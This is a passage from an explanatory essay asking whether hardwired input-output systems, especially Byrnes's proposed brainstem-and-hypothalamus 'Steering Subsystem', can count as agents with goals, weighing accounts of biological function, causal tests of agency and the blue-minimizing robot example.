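# Can a hardwired input-output system be an agent with goals? The case of brain subsystems

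## The claim that a hardwired part of the brain is not an agent

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of its own goals, as a person does. Some systems turn inputs into outputs by a fixed rule and yet seem to aim at something. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms, and someone who knew nothing about its wiring could predict its behavior quite well by supposing that it wanted the room at 20 degrees. Reflexes can also seem to have goals. A pupil narrows in bright light, and it is natural to say that it does so to protect the eye, though nobody thinks the iris has a plan. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about what, if anything, such systems lack. The question is especially difficult in the case of the brain, which contains many such circuits alongside whatever makes its owner an agent.

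Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety, argues that the mostly hardwired part of the brain is not an agent. In a series of blog posts that he began in 2022 and revised in 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which acquires its content during life, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and consists chiefly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He says people often make the mistake of treating one or the other as an independent agent. The Steering Subsystem, he writes, does not understand the world or itself and has no explicit goals for the future. It is "just a relatively simple, hardcoded input-output machine". He also denies that the Learning Subsystem is an agent, because it cannot sustain any thought without favourable signals from the Steering Subsystem.

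Byrnes came to the question through AI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces his revised series, he explains that engineers who built a general intelligence on the brain's principles would have to write its reward function. He thinks that in people this function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem. But the claim about agency is about brains, so it depends on the neuroscience and on what “agent” means.

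### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. In the second post of the series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he says a structure learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts from random weights fits this definition. So does the hippocampus, on the usual view of it as a memory system, because memory is useless to an animal that has nothing yet to recall. The brain is still not a blank slate, since the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns.

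By this test, Byrnes assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem. This includes the whole cortex, with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala counted as cortex. It also includes the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and the striatum, broadly defined as a set of structures beneath the cortex that includes the caudate, putamen and nucleus accumbens. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10 percent. Byrnes assigns the rest to the Steering Subsystem. Its main parts are the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. It also includes a few smaller structures, such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum. He argues that all of these are active and useful from birth.

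In this account, some circuits in the Steering Subsystem run innate reactions by themselves. Others send signals that train and control the Learning Subsystem, which is how the Steering Subsystem got its name. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run similar learning algorithms, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek standing among their peers. Byrnes attributes much of this difference to what each species' hardwired circuits reward. He compares these circuits to what programmers call business logic, such as the part of a tax program that implements the tax rules one after another.

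The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory processing, which matters a good deal for the question of agency. Visual input, for instance, goes to the visual cortex but also to the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks the design could hardly be otherwise, though some writers regard the duplication as an evolutionary kludge. Suppose that mice do better if they run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a hawk. The genome cannot wire the running circuit to the cortical neurons that represent such shapes, because the cortex learns from scratch and those neurons differ from mouse to mouse. So the genome has to build a separate, cruder detector in the brainstem and wire the reaction to that. For the same reason, a hardwired circuit cannot be connected directly to any concept that an animal learns during its life.

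### A thought of candy

According to Byrnes, hardwired circuits influence thoughts through a loop with several stages, even though they cannot read the content of those thoughts. The thought "I'm going to eat candy right now" illustrates how the loop works.

The thought starts in the cortex, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator in this role. The thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and it draws on the person's world model, the learned structure the brain uses to predict the results of different actions. Sensory input limits what the person can think. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can imagine candy on it but cannot think that they see candy there. Many thoughts are possible within those limits, and this one happens to come up.

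Next, a bank of learned predictors responds to the thought. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors, places most of them in the striatum, and guesses that there are hundreds or thousands. Each takes in the cortical pattern and predicts one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, salivation, goosebumps, or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Together their outputs form what he calls a scorecard. Its headings, such as goosebumps, are innate, but the grading is learned. Debt has no heading of its own, though a thought about debt may well raise the grade under one that does exist.

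Hardwired circuits provide the feedback that trains the predictors. On the first bite of an unfamiliar candy, taste signals reach the brainstem as well as the cortex, and innate circuits respond to the sugar with salivation and other reactions. If the predictors had forecast only a mild reaction, the gap between the forecast and the actual reaction produces an error signal that adjusts them. From then on, the thought of that candy is enough to raise their output. The circuits can provide this feedback without any concept of candy because they only need to react to sugar on the tongue.

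In the fifth post, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes gives a toy version of such a teaching circuit, which controls digestive enzymes. A hardwired switch sits between the predictor and the gut. By default it passes the prediction through, so the gut makes as many enzymes as the predictor suggests. If food arrives and enzymes are short, the switch overrides the predictor and turns production on. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, the switch turns it off. Because each override also corrects the predictor, the animal ends up making enzymes shortly before meals, in response to cues that play no part in the switch's rules.

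One entry on the scorecard has a special place. It is a guess at valence, Byrnes's term for the signal that marks the current thought as good or bad. The Steering Subsystem computes the actual valence, and it does so from the scorecard together with information of its own about pain, hunger, taste and the like. Sometimes it simply passes the guess along, as in the default setting of the enzyme switch. At other times it overrides the guess. Byrnes suspects that the brain also mixes the two, and a weighted average is one form the mixture could take:

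V = (1 − w) · V_guess + w · V_own

Here V_guess is the learned guess, V_own is the value that the hardwired circuits compute themselves, and w ranges from 0 (use the guess unchanged) to 1 (override it). For a healthy person in the afternoon, w may be close to 0, and the thought of candy gets a mildly positive valence. If the same person is nauseated, the scorecard still includes a forecast of eating, but signals from the body indicate sickness. The hardwired rule for that combination produces a negative valence, whatever the learned guess was.

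If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger, persists, prompts further thoughts about where the candy is, and begins to drive the muscles. If it is negative, the thought goes away and the cortex produces another. On this view, much ordinary deliberation is a series of such trials, in which a thought of candy gives way to a thought of an apple if the apple has a higher valence.

Passing guesses along also explains how people persist with plans that take time. Byrnes describes feeling cold downstairs, thinking of a cosy sweater, and walking up to fetch it. During the half-minute on the stairs, the brainstem has no warmth to respond to yet. He keeps climbing because the learned guess stays positive as long as he is thinking of the sweater. The pleasure of putting it on then confirms the guess and, with repetition, keeps it accurate.

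### How far neuroscientists accept the model

Byrnes presents all of this as his current belief and warns readers not to take it for a consensus. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", although the essay's author likes it and thinks neuroscience supports it in outline. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long survey of what brain research might offer to AI safety, summarises the two subsystems for neuroscientists as a valuable synthesis but does not evaluate the proposal separately.

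Byrnes lists likely supporters and opponents of the underlying hypothesis that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. He counts Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, and Jeff Hawkins as supporters. Hawkins gives a similar account of an "old" and a "new" brain. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Byrnes thinks most neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form.

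Byrnes's evidence varies in strength. Some developmental researchers hold that the cortex does not yet control a newborn's eye, head and limb movements, which fits the hypothesis well. Other findings on newborns are risky to rely on. For example, scientists have argued for decades over whether babies really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes instead from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that he could still explain whatever he looked at. This is some evidence, but he came up with the explanations and also judged how well they fit.

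The claim about agency does not depend on the whole hypothesis. Even if Pinker is right that the cortex comes with innate modules, the hypothalamus and brainstem might still lack a world model and explicit goals, in which case Byrnes's conclusion about them would be unaffected. Finding a rich predictive model or a represented plan inside the Steering Subsystem would weaken that conclusion.

### The argument in steps

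Byrnes makes his case in a few sentences and leaves its general principles unstated. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An agent with goals must understand something of the world.
2. An agent with goals must have explicit goals for the future: represented future outcomes that it uses to choose what it does.
3. The Steering Subsystem neither understands the world nor has explicit goals for the future.
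4. Therefore the Steering Subsystem is not an agent with goals.

Premise 1 and the first half of premise 3 together imply the conclusion, and so do premise 2 and the second half of premise 3. A critic therefore has to rebut both arguments.

The routes are not fully independent, though. To choose an action to bring about an outcome, a system needs a way to tell which actions bring about which outcomes, and that is already a modest world model. So anyone who accepts premise 2 has probably also accepted premise 1. The reverse does not hold, since a weather forecasting program has an elaborate model of the atmosphere but is not trying to bring about any weather. Byrnes similarly argues that without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could still learn to predict its sensory inputs but would have no reason to prefer one future over another.

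Premises 1 and 2 concern what an agent is, so no experiment on the hypothalamus could settle them. Premise 3 is a factual claim about brains, which Byrnes supports mostly by appeal to the design of the model. Because hardwired circuits have no direct access to learned concepts, he assumes that they have no grasp of grades, debt, popularity or soy sauce unless someone can explain how the information got there. The Asterisk essay gives a good example, in which a scientist feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. On Byrnes's theory, the shame comes in large part from the Steering Subsystem, although nothing there represents a scientist, a colleague or admiration. Learned predictors have picked up on those concepts, and they pass down only a set of scores.

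His other example, for the words "or itself", is a person who plans to have surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem. The predictors would reduce this plan to a scorecard like any other. If the scores were good, the hardwired circuits would return a positive valence, because nothing in their rule protects it from being changed. A system that understood the plan and had a goal of carrying on as before would presumably respond differently.

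Byrnes separates explicit goals from what he calls innate drives. Wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal. It has content, a person can plan around it, and having it requires a learned concept. An innate drive is the hardwired circuitry that makes some things feel good or bad. He thinks every explicit goal, including the wish for justice, traces back to such drives. He places the drives in the Steering Subsystem and the concepts in the Learning Subsystem. He grants that natural selection shaped the drives for a purpose, but he distinguishes this from the drives having a purpose of their own.

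### Five properties in one phrase

The phrase about the input-output machine and the remarks just before it ascribe five properties to the Steering Subsystem: it is simple, it is unlearned, it maps inputs to outputs, it has no world model, and it has no explicit goals. A system can have some of these properties without the others, and they differ a good deal in what they contribute to the argument. A reader can easily mistake them for a single point, so that each seems to support the rest.

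Mapping inputs to outputs does not by itself show that the Steering Subsystem isn't an agent, because every agent does it too. Every computer program maps inputs to outputs, including a chess program that searches twenty moves ahead for a checkmate. So does a person, if we count nerve signals from the senses as the input, muscle commands as the output, and the brain's current state as part of what determines the output. An agent's policy is a rule of this kind, which maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

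"Hardcoded" is only roughly true of the Steering Subsystem, though it looks more promising because it seems to mark a contrast with the flexible, learning cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* allows for some "low-dimensional, within-lifetime calibration" in the subsystem, and Byrnes gives examples in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. Another, in rats, raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus keeps a visual map, an auditory map and a map of eye movements aligned, and it can correct them if an experimenter fits the animal with prism glasses.

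In a fixed input-output system, outputs follow from inputs and present state by a rule that the system's own experience does not change. A system that keeps a tally of fights can still fit this definition, because the tally can count as part of the state while the rule (more wins, more aggression) stays the same. But the cortex could fit it too, if every synapse counts as state and the learning algorithm counts as the unchanging rule. The difference has to be one of degree. The fixed system has a handful of adjustable quantities, each with its own function, while the cortex has millions or more that could come to encode almost anything. Byrnes accepts that there is a grey area in principle, but says that each case he has looked at falls clearly on one side.

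Under premises 1 and 2, however, even a perfectly hardcoded system could be an agent. Programmers can write a chess program by hand, including the rules and the search procedure, and it will look ahead to possible positions and pick moves in order to reach them. Whether or not it counts as an agent, neither premise rules it out for never having learned anything. Hardcoding still matters as evidence. Byrnes expects the hardwired circuits to have no model of a world full of debts and colleagues because the genome cannot point to learned concepts. The second property is therefore a reason to believe the fourth, which is the one that bears on agency.

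Simplicity is the most doubtful of the five descriptions. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The essay counts this in Byrnes's favour, since a part of the brain that stores many specific instincts ought to need many specific components. But the finding seems to conflict with the word "simple". The two are compatible if "relatively simple" compares the circuits with the contents of an adult's cortex, and if a long list of separate rules counts as simple because no single rule does very much. In either case, simplicity matters little to whether the circuits have goals, since tax software can run to millions of lines without acquiring any, and a short program can search for a route through a maze.

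The argument therefore depends on the two remaining points, both stated in premise 3: the Steering Subsystem has no world model and no explicit goals. Neither point is as clear-cut as the wording suggests. The aligned maps in the superior colliculus relate the location of a flash to the eye movement that would bring it to the centre of view, which connects an action to its result, though very narrowly. That might be enough for someone who requires only that an agent understand "something" of the world, so premise 1 has to specify how much understanding it requires before it can exclude these circuits.

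The scorecard raises a similar difficulty for explicit goals. When someone thinks of candy, one of the grades is in effect a forecast of a sweet taste, and the hardwired circuits respond to that forecast when they set the valence that determines whether the thought is kept or dropped. On a generous reading, the forecast represents a future outcome and helps determine what happens next. Byrnes can reply that the Learning Subsystem does the forecasting, and that the circuits only receive a number and react to it much as they would react to sugar on the tongue, without generating alternatives or representing the candy. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on where he draws the boundary between the two subsystems. If the predictors counted as part of the Steering Subsystem, it would contain learned forecasts of its own.

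## Being built for a purpose and having a goal

One reader of Byrnes's series objected to the claim that the Steering Subsystem has no explicit goals for the future. The reader argued that the hardwired circuits come from the genes, which natural selection in effect programmed. So the circuits may lack goals for the near future, but they still exist to make sure the species survives.

Byrnes replied that this conflates two properties: having explicit goals for the future, and being the product of a process that designed the thing to accomplish goals. A sandwich has only the second property, because someone made it to be tasty and nutritious but it has no goals of its own. Byrnes has both. He wants his children to have a good life, and natural selection shaped him for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on his genes through his children and other relatives. He agrees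 with the reader that the Steering Subsystem was designed to accomplish goals, and denies only that it has explicit goals for the future.

The sandwich is an easy case, though, because it doesn't do anything. The hypothalamus detects things and responds to them, usually to the animal's benefit. A reader could agree that the sandwich has no goal and still hold that a function amounts to a goal once a system acts on it. Answering this objection requires a clearer account of what a function is.

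### What a function is

Many philosophers of biology hold that we can speak literally of what natural selection designed the hypothalamus for, even though natural selection has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* summarises one widespread account, on which claims about biological function rest entirely on natural selection and do not depend on psychological ideas of intention or purpose.

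According to Ruth Millikan's *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (2021), the biological purpose of a behavior is whatever good effect it had often enough, over the history of the species, to help explain why the animals have the mechanism for it today. "Crudely, biological function is historic survival value," she writes. For example, every blink covers the eye, untangles the eyelashes from the eyebrows, and briefly points the lashes at the toes. The purpose of blinking is to cover the eye, because only that effect kept sand out.

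Millikan extends the definition to things that never evolved in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Roughly, an item has the function F in either of two cases:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- Something that itself has the function F produced the item, and producing such items is how it normally gets F done.

A heart is an example of the first case and a sandwich of the second. Millikan thinks intentions also have functions, which match what the intentions are about. So the cook's intention to feed someone has the function of getting that person fed, and the sandwich gets its function from that intention. Byrnes was therefore justified in grouping natural selection with sandwich-making.

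A thing can have a function it can't perform. A defective can opener's function is still to open cans, even if it can't open any. A thing can also do something without having that as its function. Suppose molecules drifting at random formed an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump blood as well as the original's, but Millikan holds that it would have no function, because it has no history.

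Having a function doesn't entail having a goal. To find out what a circuit in the hypothalamus is for, a biologist has to find out what such circuits did for the animal's ancestors. Even if they kept the ancestors from starving, it doesn't follow that anything in the circuit represents starvation, food, or a future in which the animal has eaten. An explicit goal, by contrast, has to be influencing what the system does now.

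Millikan likewise concludes that blinking does not require the eye or the animal to think of sand. She adds that learning makes no difference. Suppose a woman smiles whenever a man blinks, and her smiles reinforce the habit until he blinks more often. His blinking now has a second function, to make her smile, because that effect explains why he keeps doing it. Yet thoughts of her smile, even unconscious ones, do not cause him to blink.

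Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) treats functions and goals as two ways a thing can be subject to a standard. A glacier has neither, because it isn't supposed to do anything. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it is not an agent. Butlin concludes that an agent needs more than a standard of success, but it is difficult to say what else it needs.

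### The robot that shoots blue things

Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, describes a machine that seems much more purposeful than a heart. A robot with a camera and a laser rolls forward a little, sweeps the camera around, and measures the colour of what it sees. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue patch, and moves on. Its program does nothing else. Anyone watching would say that the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue objects, and perhaps the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

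Now someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that blue things register as yellow and yellow things as blue. A machine with the goal of reducing the number of blue objects would have a reason to prevent this. The robot does not try to, although it would shoot the person holding the lens if they were wearing blue. Once the lens is on, a machine with that goal could still compensate by shooting whatever registers as yellow. The robot keeps shooting whatever registers as blue, so it destroys yellow objects and rolls past blue ones, because its program has no instruction to protect the camera or correct for lenses.

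A person could make the same mistake. Someone who hated blue objects and unknowingly wore inverting glasses would shoot yellow ones too. A failure in strange conditions may show only that the system has been deceived, so it is weak evidence that the system has no goal. Alexander deals with this by adding a module with human-level intelligence that can watch what the robot does but has no control over the laser. The module notices the lens and understands that the robot is now hitting the wrong things, but the laser fires exactly as before. In another variant, a grey projector casts a blue hologram, and the robot keeps shooting the hologram and ignoring the projector, even after the module has learned how projectors work.

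A goal of getting rid of whatever looks blue to the robot would explain the lens case, but not the rest of its behavior. A robot with that goal could also turn its camera to a blank wall, and it would have no reason to keep firing at a hologram that never fades. Alexander compares adding exceptions until the supposed goal matches everything the robot does to overfitting a curve, which means drawing a line so contorted that it passes through every data point and predicts nothing new. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and thinks the goal belonged to its makers.

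The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had made a similar point about living things. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argue that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than maximizers of fitness, because natural selection cannot respond to one animal's particular situation. Human taste buds, for example, suited ancestors who were often short of calories. If they aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but this doesn't happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes the comparison with a toaster, which will not reshape itself if someone tries to cram in a whole loaf.

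Someone who thinks fitness is the organism's goal can reply that the organism is merely mistaken, and that it maximizes expected fitness using expectations that used to be accurate. A chess program also makes bad moves when it misjudges a position, but its goal is still to win. This reply works only if better information would change the behavior, as it would for the chess program. Many people know that contraception reduces the number of their descendants, and they use it for that reason.

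### A causal test for agents

In the cases of the lens, the toaster and contraception, an action's effect changes, and we can ask whether the behavior changes to match. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a formal definition. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper presents this definition as either an alternative to or an elaboration of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.

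A company that sets its prices to maximize profit passes the test, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it chose to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can reach the cheese on the right by not slipping, or the cheese on the left by slipping, so its chances are:

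Choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choose left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

It should choose right. Now the experimenters move the cheese so that q = 0.1, and they let the mouse learn the new odds, for instance by running many trials. The two results swap, so choosing right now gives 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore switch to the left.

More generally, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is positive if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and negative if one is above and the other below. The mouse should therefore respond to the ice as well as to the cheese. If the floor becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25 while the cheese stays on the right, the mouse does best to set off to the left, since it will probably slip and end up going right.

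A second mouse always goes right, whatever happens. Before the change it gets the cheese as often as the first mouse does, and an observer could never tell the two apart. After the change its success rate falls to 30 percent and stays there. By the definition, only the first mouse is an agent. The definition therefore has an advantage over looking only at how well a system's actual behavior fits some goal, since the second mouse's behavior fitted perfectly until the cheese moved.

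The method can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the floor is, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. But if the mouse values cheese only for some further effect that the experimenters left out of their model, the method will label the cheese as the final goal.

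### The thermostat and its makers

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops below the set point, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so this larger system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

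Byrnes's reader could welcome this. Suppose that sugar stopped nourishing people but still tasted the same. The circuits that respond to sweetness would presumably go on making it pleasant, just as taste buds have not adjusted to a diet of cheeseburgers. Over many generations, though, natural selection would probably weaken or reverse the response. So the circuits adapt only in combination with natural selection. The reader was right that something adjusts its behavior to consequences, but that something includes thousands of generations of ancestors. One person's hypothalamus should not be credited with what that whole system achieves, any more than a thermostat should be credited with knowing how heaters work.

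The definition allows natural selection to be part of an agent, strange as that may seem, because it requires only that behavior would change if its consequences changed, not that anything represents those consequences. This is a weaker requirement than the explicit goals in Byrnes's argument. A system could pass the causal test and still lack explicit goals, as natural selection presumably does, since it represents no future. Failing the test is more informative, because a system that uses a represented outcome to choose its actions ought to change its behavior when it gets reliable information that those actions now lead to a different outcome.

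### Frozen policies

Some trained programs, like the thermostat, don't count as agents when their makers are left out of the analysis. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Engineers sometimes stop the adjustment once the program performs well enough, leaving its policy fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the fixed policy generally is not, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

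Freezing a program doesn't change how it plays a game it has already learned, so it would be odd if a skilful player stopped being an agent when an engineer switched off its learning. Butlin holds that it remains an agent, because he thinks agency depends on how the system came to act as it does.

He compares two well-known neural networks. AlexNet learned to label photographs by receiving the correct label after each attempt. Its answers had no effect on which photograph came next, so it had no way to learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score alone, and its moves did affect what appeared next on the screen. For each possible move it keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow in the long run, and it corrects the estimate by the error

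R + γ Q(next) − Q(now)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing but leads to treasure. Once DQN has a high estimate for taking the treasure, opening the door produces a positive error, and the estimate for opening the door rises as well. DQN comes to open the door because of what this makes possible. For Butlin, learning that is sensitive to means and ends in this way is what gives a system goals. A frozen DQN still has that history, so it still acts for the sake of reward.

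Butlin's view also has an awkward result. Engineers could train another network to imitate DQN's moves, in the way that AlexNet learned its labels. The copy might behave identically in every situation, yet Butlin denies that it is an agent. On his view, one of two identical systems can be an agent and the other not because their pasts differ, whereas Kenton and colleagues consider only present behavior, including how the system would behave if things were different.

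Hardwired circuits fail the causal test if they don't adapt, and they fail Butlin's test because they did not learn. Butlin took the learning requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and he admits that it needs more defense than he gives it. Dennett had objected that it is unclear why learning could establish the right links between the world, an inner state and behavior if evolution or design could not. This objection has some force. If two systems respond to means and ends equally well, it is hard to see why one should lack goals merely because its abilities were there from the start.

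The causal test does not exclude all hardwired systems, though many fail it. A man with severe amnesia can no longer form lasting memories, but if someone tells him that the shop has moved to the other end of the street, he turns round and walks the other way. A program that takes a map of a maze as input and searches it for a route will choose a different route if the map shows a new wall, although its code never changes. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is so easy to tell them about changes and see them respond, and the same reasoning should apply to hardwired systems. A frozen program fails if it reacts only to patterns on the screen and cannot take in the information that its buttons now do something else. To judge the Steering Subsystem, we therefore need to know not only that its rules are fixed but also whether information about the consequences of its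 actions can reach those rules and change what it does.

Some subsystems may receive a little of this information, such as the hypothalamic circuit that tallies a mouse's won fights. If attacking led to defeat, the mouse would win less often and the circuit would make it less aggressive. That resembles adapting to consequences, though one could again say that only the tally has changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes and in how much detail, so the same learning system can count as one agent or two. Even if we describe the circuit as adapting, it adjusts only one quantity in response to one kind of outcome. If winning fights began to harm the mouse in a way the circuit does not register, the circuit would still raise aggression after each victory.

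### Do all goals come from functions?

Byrnes treats having explicit goals and having a function as separate properties that a person happens to combine. Millikan thinks they are more closely related. According to Metapsychology's review of her 2004 book, *Varieties of Meaning*, she rejects the common view that a person's intention not to blink is a real purpose while the blink reflex has a purpose only metaphorically. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, she classifies purposes such as this intention as one form of biological purpose. If she is right, Byrnes's reply may beg the question.

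Byrnes needs only the claim that something can have a purpose without having a goal, and Millikan's account allows this. She holds that every intentional purpose is a biological purpose, but not that every biological purpose is intentional. In her account, a purpose is intentional when the animal achieves it by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. Neither a blink reflex nor a sandwich works that way. She can therefore agree with Byrnes that the hypothalamus could have a function without having an explicit goal, and disagree only about how fundamental that difference is.

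Subrena Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, thinks the difference between a person's purposes and those of their parts is deeper than Millikan allows. She uses biology's distinction between proximate explanations, which cite what is at work in the animal now, and ultimate explanations, which cite its evolutionary past. She argues that a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense, while the neural mechanisms behind them are purposeful in the ultimate sense. Even if both have biological functions, it doesn't follow that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions.

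When the accidental double scratches an itch, Millikan says that the scratching has no function, and she would also deny that it has a purpose. Many people would find it obvious that the double is trying to relieve the itch. Anyone who agrees thinks that goals can exist without functions, and so has a further reason to distinguish the two. Neither answer helps Byrnes's reader with the hypothalamus, since nobody doubts that it has an evolutionary history.

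An opponent could still insist that a selected function is a goal, even without representation. Hearts and eyelids would then have goals too. The Steering Subsystem would have goals in the same sense as a can opener, which Byrnes has already conceded. He would have to change how he uses the word "goal", but not his claims about what the circuits do.

Millikan raises a harder problem for the view that functions are not goals, because she thinks inner representations can be very simple. Her model is the honeybee's dance, whose angle varies with the direction of the nectar. The dance is both a map of where the nectar is and an instruction to go there, with no separation between the two. If the dancer and the watching bees were parts of one animal, she says, that animal would have primitive thoughts of goals to achieve. The superior colliculus, with its aligned maps of sights and eye movements,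 looks rather like this arrangement within a single animal. So if Millikan's standard for representation is right, even someone who agrees that functions are not goals might find very simple goals in the brainstem.

### Where inherited drives belong

Hunger seems to involve both a function and a goal. Natural selection produced it, and its function is to get the animal fed. But people also say they want to eat, and they plan accordingly.

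In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander describes how this may have come about. Organisms first evolved specific behaviors, such as growing toward the light or mating with anything that has a red dot on its back. As animals became more complicated, they evolved drives such as hunger and lust and had to work out how to satisfy them. Alexander, for example, inherited hunger but no instruction to eat Swiss cheese from the refrigerator, and had to work that out himself.

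The causal test separates these parts fairly well. If someone moves the cheese to another shelf, or replaces it with wax and tells him so, Alexander will change his plan, so getting something to eat is one of his goals. The circuitry behind the hunger does not adjust in the same way. It does not reduce his appetite when food becomes too plentiful for his own good, although a lower appetite might then serve its function better. So the drive has a function, while the goal of eating the cheese belongs to the whole person, who has the concepts needed to represent cheese and refrigerators. A newborn may have the drive almost without the goal. Its crying and sucking get it fed, but on Byrnes's account it has not yet learned any concept of milk.

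Drives shape what people want for its own sake, but Byrnes's own example suggests that the goals a drive produces need not be about the drive's function. He wants his children to have a good life, and natural selection presumably favoured parental love because it helped parents pass on their genes. Parents might discover that the hospital sent them home with the wrong baby ten years ago. Their love would have been failing at its function all that time, since the child carries none of their genes, but most would still want the child to have a good life.

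## Whether agency is a fact about a system or a way of describing it

A thermostat considered apart from its designers is not an agent by the causal adaptation test, but it is one by other definitions. Some of these definitions may be wrong. It may also be that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent, and that people call it one whenever that description is convenient. In that case, Byrnes's claim that the Steering Subsystem is not an agent would be a choice of words, and we would learn little about the brain from it.

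### One thermostat, several verdicts

The broadest definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which includes "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches a heater. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, place it at the bottom of the textbook's scale of sophistication, as a standard example of a simple reflex agent, which applies fixed rules to whatever it currently senses. A robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been is one step up. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time is higher still, and a taxi that also weighs cost and comfort is above that.

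The Steering Subsystem is plainly an agent in this sense, and so is a smoke alarm. Byrnes has no reason to object, because the definition does not require a system to have goals of its own. Adlam and colleagues themselves use a stricter definition, under which an agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. This excludes the thermostat. They do not think theirs is the only correct definition, and they allow that different fields may need different ones.

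Philosophers of action also tend to require more than sensors and effectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which is closely connected with acting for a reason. A woman who flips a switch because she wants light, and believes that the switch will provide it, acts for a reason. If the light also alerts a burglar, she alerts him, but not intentionally. A thermostat flips a switch too, but on the usual understanding of desire and belief it neither wants warmth nor believes that heaters provide it, so it is not an agent on the standard view.

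This view may describe only one kind of agency. The encyclopedia entry allows that simpler creatures could have a more basic kind that involves no representation. Pacherie (2026) similarly argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of elementary agents.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) offers such an account, with three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by its own norms. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three. It builds and repairs its own membrane, powers its own swimming, and will fall apart if it does not find food, so it has a standard of success that no observer had to supply. A Parkinson's tremor does not count as agency because the movements follow no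 norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits by its own norm, but the warming is not the kitten's agency because the mother is the one acting.

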